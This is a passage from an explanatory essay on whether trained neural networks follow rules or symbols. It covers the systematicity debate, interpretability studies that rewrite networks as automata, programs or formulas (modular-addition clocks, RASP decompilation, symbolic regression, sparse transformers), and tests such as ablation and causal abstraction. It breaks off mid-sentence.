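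Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in 2023 to have met the challenge with an ordinary network and a special training method. They trained the network on many tiny artificial languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat the previous disc three times". For each language, it had to work out a new combination from a few examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the trained network and found that it did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training. All the training languages, for example, had exactly three operation words, and no operation could produce more than eight discs. The network also behaved unsystematically on many problems of the kind it was trained on.

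These failures were observed in one small network. Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Lake and Baroni studied only behaviour and did not show why their training should produce systematicity. This objection would apply even to a network that made no mistakes, and answering it requires examining the learned mechanism.

### Rules as approximations

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist trained in physics, took a position between Fodor and Pylyshyn on one side and Rumelhart and McClelland on the other. He argued in 1988 that rules describe a network in the way that Newtonian mechanics describes matter. Newton's laws predict the path of a cricket ball very accurately but fail for an electron in an atom. Quantum mechanics covers both, and explains why Newton's laws work so well for large objects. Smolensky believed that the exact laws of thought describe the activity of many small units,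 and that symbolic rules approximate those laws under suitable conditions.

His example was a network he had built with Mary Riley to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current if a resistance goes up. Given a consistent question and unlimited time, the network gave answers that obeyed Ohm's law, although the law was not written anywhere in it. When it had too little time or the question was contradictory, its answers broke the law but were often still sensible.

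On this view, a rule holds within a limited range, and we should be able to predict where it fails from an account of the units, as we can from the weights for 1-5-7.

### Skill without a theory

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, doubted that every skill has an underlying theory. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they attributed the assumption that every skill has one to a tradition running from Plato through Descartes to early AI. A theory, in their sense, uses rules to relate context-free features, which mean the same wherever they occur. "There is a knight on this square" is a context-free feature of a chess position, but whether the knight is well placed depends on the rest of the board. The brothers thought that a master sees this at once because the position is similar to ones the master has met before.

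In an earlier book they had described an experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had to add numbers spoken at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master, and he held his own. This suggests that he was not consciously working through rules, but it does not exclude unconscious rules, the kind that linguists had in mind for the past tense.

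The brothers saw neural networks as support for their view, because a network can acquire a skill without anyone supplying a theory of it. They considered the objection that the units inside a trained network detect features, so the network must contain a theory after all. They replied that these features may make no sense to a person, and that they depend on the network's training examples and change as it receives more. This gives a reason to doubt that a short, stable description exists but, like von Neumann's remarks on triangles, does not prove that there is none.

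### The governor

Tim van Gelder, another philosopher, offered a different alternative to rules in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He compared two ways of keeping a steam engine at a constant speed. A rule-following controller would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to turn the steam valve, turn it, and start again. James Watt's governor, from the 1780s, does the same job without these steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and up, and a linkage closes the valve a little. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the linkage opens the valve.

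Van Gelder argued that no part of the governor is a symbol and that its operation has no separate steps. The arms and the speed affect each other at the same time. He suggested that minds may work more like the governor than like the rule-following controller.

An equation describes the arms very well:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r a constant for friction. The first term on the right swings the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third slows their movement. When the spindle turns steadily and the arms have stopped moving, the first two terms balance, so cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms 30 cm long settle at about 34° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 58° when it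 turns 75 times.

This equation is a formal description in symbols with fixed meanings, although it isn't a list of discrete rules. The governor is therefore a counterexample to the view that intelligent control must consist of following rules, but not to the view that a theory can describe such control. Van Gelder would have agreed, since he wanted cognitive scientists to use this kind of mathematics. Some philosophers dispute his claim about representation. William Bechtel argued that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because it stands in for the speed in controlling the valve.

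The theory of the governor is convenient partly because the governor has so few parts. The equations of a large network are just as exact, but they contain billions of weights. A much shorter account is possible only if the network has some further organisation, and researchers have recently looked for that organisation in language models.

### Symbol-like variables in language models

Systematic behaviour has become a poor guide to whether a system uses symbols internally, which weakens one of the main supports for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that networks now do many of the things that once counted as evidence for symbols in the human mind. For instance, they combine familiar ideas in new ways, and about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had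 a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences. Griffiths and colleagues still think that symbols help to describe what problem a mind or network is solving, as distinct from how it solves it, because language, code and mathematics are themselves symbolic systems.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined how Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, completes simple word patterns. Each prompt contained two groups of three words that followed the same pattern, either ABA or ABB, and then the first two words of a third group. For example, after "cup hat cup, sun pen sun, key map", the answer is "key". The words were random, so the model could not rely on familiar combinations. It was right 95% of the time.

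Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three kinds of attention head, components that select earlier positions in a text and pass information from them to a later one. Heads in the early layers identify whether the last word of each complete group has the role of A or B. Heads in the middle layers use these roles to predict whether A or B comes next. Heads in the late layers find the word that has that role in the unfinished group. In programming terms, A and B are variables, and the final step looks up a variable's value.

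Their main test used pairs of prompts such as "cup hat cup" (ABA) and "hat cup cup" (ABB). Both end in "cup", but the final "cup" is A in the first and B in the second. When the researchers copied the early heads' output at that word from one prompt to the other, the model's preference shifted towards the other pattern's answer. Because the word was the same in both prompts, the copied information must have been about its role in the pattern.

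They made three other checks. The heads attended to the positions the account predicts. The outputs of the early and middle heads were alike when the part was the same, even if the words differed, while those of the late heads depended on the word. The probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero as they removed the heads, but when they instead removed the least relevant heads in the same layers, it reached zero only when almost none were left.

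These results mostly favour Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a systematic network implements symbols, but one finding favours Smolensky. The outputs of the early and middle heads also carried some information about the particular word, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter when only the logical form should count.

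### Where the variables come from

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar puzzle. To detect symbol-like variables, they calculated the average internal state for A and for B. They then subtracted one average from a network's state, added the other, and counted how often the network switched to the answer the other pattern would give.

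The network's answer almost never switched after training on 200 examples, but always switched after training on 100,000 or more. With a vocabulary of 100 words, a network trained on two patterns got the puzzle right, but its answer switched only 5% of the time, compared with 95% for a network trained on ten patterns. In another experiment, some words appeared only as A in training and others only as B. When this was true of every word, networks still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, but the switch hardly ever worked, probably because they had learned which words appear as A and which as B.

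The network's design mattered much less. Variables also emerged in networks that lacked transformer features that seem useful for handling symbols, and even in plain layered networks without attention.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that a network's architecture does not guarantee symbols, since the same architecture produced both kinds of solution. But Li and Webb's results also suggest an explanation of systematicity that does not depend on architecture. Varied data make shortcuts fail, and training then tends to produce a method that works for any word. Some networks with small vocabularies developed variables only when training continued well after they had solved the puzzle.

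### An equation for the internal states

Smolensky also proposed a way for a network to store structured symbols as lists of numbers. Each symbol has a filler, such as a word, and a role, such as "subject of the sentence". The network multiplies each filler by its role and adds up the results. In the simplest case, let A be 1, B be 2 and C be 3, and let the roles be first and second place in a list of two numbers. The pair CA is then (3, 1). To change it to BA, we subtract "C in first place", which is (3, 0), and add "B in first place", which is (2, 0), to get (2, 1). A real network may stretch and rotate these numbers, so someone reading them would not see the structure.

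In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues tested whether networks arrive at this scheme unaided. They fitted an equation of this form to the internal states of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, then replaced the model's states for each question with those calculated from the equation. The model answered almost as accurately as before on six tasks in logic, code, grammar and arithmetic.

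They also edited the states, as in the step from CA to BA. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" in its role as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then usually responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, about 90% worked.

McCoy and colleagues regard this as support for Smolensky's 1988 position. The edits work too often for the symbols to be a convenient fiction, but they also fail too often for the model to be an exact symbol system. Some failures might instead come from flaws in the fitted equation, but a second experiment also supports their view. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's internal state at the full stop. For one layer of GPT-OSS, it got 71% of complex sentences exactly right from the model's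 real states and 96% from the states given by the equation. The equation seems to be a cleaned-up version of a structure that the model contains only approximately.

The result also counts against the strongest form of the Dreyfus argument, at least for these tasks, since "polite" makes much the same contribution in different positions. But the researchers chose the tasks and supplied the roles, and the equation describes how the model stores information without explaining how the model computes it. The description also isn't very short, since it contains a fitted list of numbers for every word and role, and each layer needs its own version.

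### Evidence for pattern matching

The results are different for everyday reasoning, where the relevant roles are much less obvious. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about ordinary events. Most people and models know that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on. Many get it wrong when the soup is on the table, where it gets colder whether or not the stove is on. People answered 71% of the questions correctly on average, and the models tended to find the same questions hard. Both were also better at reasoning about whether a city was to the north of someone than whether a painting was, although the geometry is the same.

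Studdiford and Lupyan then found units inside the models that responded to the structure of a situation and others that responded to its particular content. By disturbing these units, they found that the content units were mainly responsible for the resemblance to people's answers. This finding is the closest to the Dreyfus view because it suggests that the response depends on the whole situation and not on a rule applied to a few abstract features.

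It explains why models resemble people, but not how they get the right answers. Two of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average, and their answers were less like people's.

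## When has a trained network been rewritten as a program or a formula?

One of the fullest descriptions of any trained network is of a small transformer that learned to add. Arithmetic has exact rules, but nobody has a complete set of rules for reasoning about things like soup and stoves, so it is hard to say what a finished description of a model's everyday reasoning would look like.

### Addition on a clock

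Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113 (addition modulo 113). They trained it on the correct answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The shortest description of what the network learned is "(a + b) mod 113". This formula predicts the outputs almost perfectly, but it is not faithful to how the network computes them. Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle, like a position on a clock face, and adds the angles, with no part of it adding the numbers themselves and then dividing.

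The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. One step around the face is then 360°/7, or about 51.4°. To add 5 and 4, we turn the hand by five steps (257.1°) and then by four (205.7°), for a total of 462.9°. That is one full turn plus 102.9°, which is two steps, and 2 is the remainder when we divide 9 by 7.

The transformer represents each angle by its cosine and sine. If w is the size of one step, it combines the two angles using these identities:

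cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only when c is the right answer. With a modulus of 113, however, the steps are so small that the answers on either side score 0.998. The network gets around this by using several clocks at once, whose hands move at different speeds. On a clock of frequency k, adding 1 moves the hand by k steps. These are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 with two frequencies:

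| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Every frequency gives the right answer a score of 1, but a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at the other. The right answer beats the next best by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

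The network's weights and its neurons' activity both support this account. Only six of 56 possible frequencies are prominent in the weights that encode the input numbers, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five of those. The output layer reads the neurons' activity along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. Along each direction, a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation in activity.

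Interventions gave similar results. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its answers much worse, but removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. When the researchers replaced the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula therefore adds slightly better than the network does, which is a small flaw in a description of the network. It accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores and leaves out whatever makes them less clean.

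The description also helped explain "grokking", a delayed jump in a network's accuracy on new data. The network soon memorised its training pairs but got new pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the clock mechanism had been growing gradually since about pass 1,400. The network began to get new pairs right once training, which penalised large weights, had removed most of the memorised answers.

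All this took a lot of manual work on one task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how later researchers extended the idea to other operations, such as combining permutations, and found that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses experiments and mathematical analysis to explain how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks.

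### Automata from recurrent networks

Other researchers have tried to extract descriptions automatically. Many of them worked on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, called the state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also updates its state after each symbol, but it has only a limited number of separate states. For example, an automaton with the states "even" and "odd" can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s by switching state at every 1.

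In the 1990s, researchers turned networks into automata by dividing the range of each number in the network's state into intervals and treating each combination of intervals as one automaton state. With only two intervals per number, a network with 50 numbers in its state has 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) avoided this explosion by using an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. Angluin's algorithm learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether particular strings are acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies.

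Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher. They ran it to find out whether it accepted a string. They checked a proposed automaton against a rough second automaton, which they built by grouping the network's states into a few regions. When the two automata classified a string differently, they ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. If the rough one was wrong, they split one of its regions in two and compared the automata again.

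For networks trained on seven standard languages of 0s and 1s, the method found the correct automaton in less than two seconds each. For networks trained on randomly generated ten-state automata, it usually produced automata with about ten states, which classified about 99.9% of 1,000-symbol strings the same way the network did. The interval method did not finish within 1,000 seconds on the same networks and often produced more than 60,000 states.

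The counterexamples sometimes exposed mistakes in the network. One network had learned to accept strings with balanced brackets and made no errors on its roughly 44,600 training examples. A finite automaton needs a separate state for each depth of nesting, so it cannot handle unlimited depth, and each counterexample led the algorithm to add one more level. Eventually the method found a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted, although random sampling had found none.

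Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses, with no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. The method soon discovered that the network also wrongly accepted "25.net". After three minutes the best automaton had 134 states and did little better than guessing on the training examples, and the method found nothing better before the time limit. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes this network. That is plausible, but Angluin's algorithm also copes badly with noise, so it might have missed a simpler description with a few exceptions. Even when the method succeeds, it doesn't prove that the extracted automaton matches the network, because the two automata can agree with each other and still differ from the network on an untested string.

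### Python from recurrent networks

An automaton with many states can still be hard to read. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) converted recurrent networks into short Python programs. Their system searches for a very small network that performs a task without error, then simplifies its weights without changing its outputs. Next it records the network's states and checks whether they form tight clusters or a regular grid. If so, it labels them with bits or whole numbers, makes a table of how each label depends on the previous one and the new input, and looks for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

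One network learned to add two binary numbers, reading from the lowest digit upwards. Its states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The extracted program adds the two input digits and the carry at each step. It outputs 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1. To add 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01), it first adds 1 + 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. Then it adds 1 + 0 + 1, again outputs 0 and carries 1, and finally outputs the carried 1. The answer is 100, binary for 4.

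Engineers know this method as the ripple-carry adder. Michaud and colleagues used verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network might still fail on inputs much longer than those it was trained on.

A program can also be correct but hard to understand. One network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification step, the system turned the network into code with constants such as 198, 190 and 483, which cancel out. With simplification, the code stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both versions compute the same function, but only the second is short enough to reason with.

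The system solved 32 of 62 tasks, and Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly. It handled binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues traced the failures to two main causes. In some networks, noise in the states put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. Other networks, such as those that had to find the most common number in a list, stored information as a continuous quantity. In both cases, the states did not form the neat, separate points that the method needs. They say many of the failures came close to working.

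### Transformers as programs

Transformers look back at all the earlier symbols at once instead of updating a single state, so describing them requires a different kind of program. RASP, a small programming language introduced in 2021, has operations that match those of a transformer. It can select earlier positions in a text, average the information found there and apply a function at each position. Researchers could soon compile RASP programs into transformers, but turning a trained transformer into a RASP program was harder. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2023 method that restricts a transformer's weights during training to those that correspond to a valid program.

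Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They began with an exact translation, which is possible if linear formulas can replace all of the transformer's rescaling steps. The result was usually far too long to read. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. They then removed every line that made little difference to the output and, where they could, replaced learned tables of numbers with standard operations. This reduced the program to three lines, which work out each character's share of the string and give the highest score to the character with the largest share.

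Another program describes a transformer that learned strings of balanced brackets nested up to four deep. The program calculates what share of the string so far is opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start. It allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share. After "((", the shares are 2/3, 0 and 1/3, and 2/3 is less than 4/3, so a third bracket may follow. After "((((", they are 4/5, 0 and 1/5, and 4/5 is not less than 4/5, so a fifth may not. Because there is only one marker, its share shrinks as the string gets longer, which keeps the comparison accurate at any length.

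Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if a short program gave the same output as the transformer for at least 90% of strings. Extraction succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks where transformers learned to handle the longer strings, and on none of the six where they didn't.

This pattern makes sense, because a transformer that handles strings three times as long as any it was trained on has probably learned a rule that does not depend on length, while one that fails may rely on many separate shortcuts. The method may also miss a short program that exists, for instance if no linear formula can replace one of the rescaling steps. The 90% standard is fairly lenient, because a program that meets it can differ from the transformer on one string in ten.

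### Formulas for a network's parts

For continuous quantities such as forces and speeds, a formula is often a better description than a program. Symbolic regression automatically searches for a formula that fits the data. A typical search combines variables, constants and operations at random, keeps the formulas that are short and accurate, and varies them, much as Thompson's computer evolved circuits. But the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of variables.

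Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made the search for formulas manageable by first training a network and then fitting a formula to each of its parts. If a law combines two unknown functions, each with a billion candidate formulas, a direct search has to consider 10¹⁸ pairs. Once a network has learned the two functions separately, each can be fitted on its own, and the search has to consider only two billion candidates.

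They trained networks to predict how simulated particles accelerate. For each pair of particles, one part of the network calculates a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and another part turns the total into an acceleration. This layout resembles Newton's mechanics, where an object's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass.

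The messages matched the true forces only when the training kept them short. With 100 numbers per message and no pressure to use fewer, they bore almost no relation to the forces. When each message had only as many numbers as there were dimensions of space, the match was nearly perfect. Symbolic regression on one such message gave

message ≈ m₂(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)/r³

where m₂ is the other particle's mass, r the distance between the two, and Δx and Δy their separations along two axes. Since Δx and Δy grow in proportion to r, the message weakens as 1/r², which is Newton's law of gravity. The method also recovered the law for springs and a force that switches off at short distances, though it did not always succeed.

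Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem whose answer nobody knew. They trained a network on data from a simulation of the universe to predict the density of matter around a clump of dark matter, given the masses, positions and speeds of its neighbours. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

In a further test, they left the densest 20% of clumps out of the training data. On the remaining clumps, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the densest clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142 but the formula's only to 0.089. This is an excellent result for astronomy, but it also means that the formula described a regularity in the data better than it described the network, which behaved quite differently on new cases.

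### Orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a general-purpose transformer, without a structure based on physics, would also learn a force law. The model had 109 million parameters and was trained on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

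They then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

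The experiment shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a network has learned the law behind the data. The network's method could still have a short description. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further, then fitted formulas to its predictions on a new task rather than to the parts that predict orbits. A symbolic regression program also returns its best formula even when no simple formula fits well.

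The network may have been using a different law. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions very accurately from the shapes of their orbits, without the concept of gravitational force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for both kinds of law in transformers trained on a simplified version of the task.

Liu and colleagues first identified a problem with how the original experiment represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

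What their transformers learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, the dimensions of the elliptical orbit could be calculated almost exactly from the network's internal states, and the force less accurately. With only two, it was the other way round. This is roughly what geometry would suggest. Three points are enough to fix an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and more points help to average out noise. Two points are not enough, but together with the acceleration they determine the next position:

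next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The transformers with the longer history made better predictions, so Newton's law was the less useful one for this task. Liu and colleagues admit that their method detects only quantities they already know to look for. It also shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. Still, a researcher who tested such a network only for Newton's law could wrongly conclude that it had learned no law.

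### Networks trained to be described

Cranmer and colleagues found a readable force law partly because they had trained their network to keep its messages short. OpenAI applied the same idea to text with language models whose weights are mostly zero, such as the one that closes quotation marks. To train these models, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) kept the largest weights in each table after each step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

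They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it with every other part fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections.

A circuit with 7 parts and 4 connections decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and chooses two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets among ten symbols would give an average of 0.2, and the model would correctly close both. Two among 40 symbols would give 0.05, and the model would wrongly close only one.

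Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The description passed a demanding test because it correctly predicted errors on a kind of input the researchers had not used to find it. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids the problem because it compares the brackets with the start marker rather than a fixed threshold.

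Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

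They doubt that sparse models will ever match the best ordinary ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with a translation between their internal states at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce a single mark. They call these results preliminary.

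Later, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined the surviving weights one at a time and reported that a substantial fraction of them can be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary models. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), weight-sparse models are still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training them still takes much more computation than training ordinary models.

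### What the successes have in common

All the networks that were successfully rewritten are small by current standards. But small size does not guarantee a short description, as the email network and the transformers that failed on longer strings show. It seems to matter more that the task is exact and that the network has really learned it. Addition and bracket matching follow rules without exceptions, so a network that gets new cases right must behave much as the rule requires. Most of what a language model learns is less regular. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could express a whole language model, although the model may contain small programs for particular tasks.

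In most of the successes, the answer was also one that mathematicians or engineers already knew. The identities for adding angles are centuries old, computers have long used ripple-carry adders, and theorists had proposed some of Huang and colleagues' programs before anyone extracted them. Training may tend to find the same good solutions that people do, or researchers may recognise only the mechanisms they already know and overlook or give up on the rest.

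Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied networks trained on other kinds of modular arithmetic and notes that exact analysis is harder for them, because not all of these operations have a known analytical algorithm to look for. The dark-matter formula is the clearest exception, since nobody had written it down before, but Cranmer and colleagues found it in a network whose layout they had designed to make such formulas easy to extract.

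## How can one tell whether a description matches the mechanism?

Researchers who recognise a familiar algorithm in a network may be right about what the network computes but wrong about how. For example, the three-neuron network described earlier computes XOR, which means it fires if exactly one of x and y is active. It combines two detectors, one for x without y and one for y without x. Another design has one unit for "x OR y", one for "x AND y", and an output unit that fires if the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off. Both designs give the correct output for all four combinations of inputs, so we cannot tell from the outputs which one a network uses.

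### Removing a part

We can tell the designs apart by interfering with them. Ablation means removing a part and observing what changes. The table shows the output when we hold one unit at 0:

| x, y | Either design, intact | Two detectors, without "x but not y" | OR and AND, without AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each design makes one mistake, but on a different input. Someone who had the wrong design in mind would have predicted the wrong mistake.

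In a larger network, holding a unit at 0 can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the information the unit carries. If its value normally stays close to 5, later units may depend on receiving about 5. Researchers therefore often fix the unit at its average value instead, as Gao and colleagues did when they isolated circuits in their sparse models.

Ablation is better for testing a description than for finding one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried ablation and other methods from brain research on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off, such as those that add the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the chip). Jonas and Kording used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors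 as the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor that ran three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were needed for only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only Donkey Kong stops without it.

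The other methods also found patterns that explained little. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Another method checks whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A third method summarised all the transistors' activity with six signals. Some of these matched real features of the design, namely the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but nobody could work out from them how the chip carries out an instruction.

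Jonas and Kording had complete data on the chip and could intervene anywhere in it, much like someone studying a trained network. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a game. They also think the hard part of understanding a brain is guessing the right structure and that testing a guess would be reasonably easy, but later work on neural networks suggests that testing is hard too.

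### Swapping internal values

Most descriptions of a mechanism include intermediate values. Researchers test for such a value with an interchange intervention, in which they copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first calculates S = a + b and then adds c. We run the network on (1, 2, 3), where S is 3, and on (4, 5, 7), where S is 9. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace S with 9, its value from the second run. If the description is right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Someone else might propose that the network first calculates T = b + c and then adds a. If that is right, replacing T with its value from the second run should give 1 + 12 = 13.

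Networks often spread a variable over several units. Let our network have two hidden units with the values

h₁ = a + b + 3c

h₂ = a + b − c

and let its output be (h₁ + h₂)/2, which equals a + b + c. The units' values are 12 and 0 for (1, 2, 3), and 30 and 2 for (4, 5, 7). If we copy only h₁, the output is (30 + 0)/2 = 15, which fits neither description.

However, S always equals (h₁ + 3h₂)/4, and c equals (h₁ − h₂)/4. We can convert h₁ = 12 and h₂ = 0 into S = 3 and c = 3, replace S with 9, and convert back to h₁ = 18 and h₂ = 6. The output is now (18 + 6)/2 = 12, as the first description predicts.

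No such conversion exists for T, because each unit has the same value for the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), although T is 5 for one input and 4 for the other. The test therefore supports S and rules out T.

The general idea is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that changing the variables always has the same effect as making the corresponding changes in the network. In practice, researchers test only values that real inputs can produce. Even if our adding network accepts only single digits, it has 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs to swap between, so researchers usually test a sample of these pairs. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

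Yang and colleagues carried out a simple interchange intervention by copying attention heads' outputs between "cup hat cup" and "hat cup cup". They copied the outputs unchanged, so they needed no map. In other studies, a computer searches for a map by adjusting it step by step, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

### When the map does the work

This search can succeed too easily. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under five conditions:

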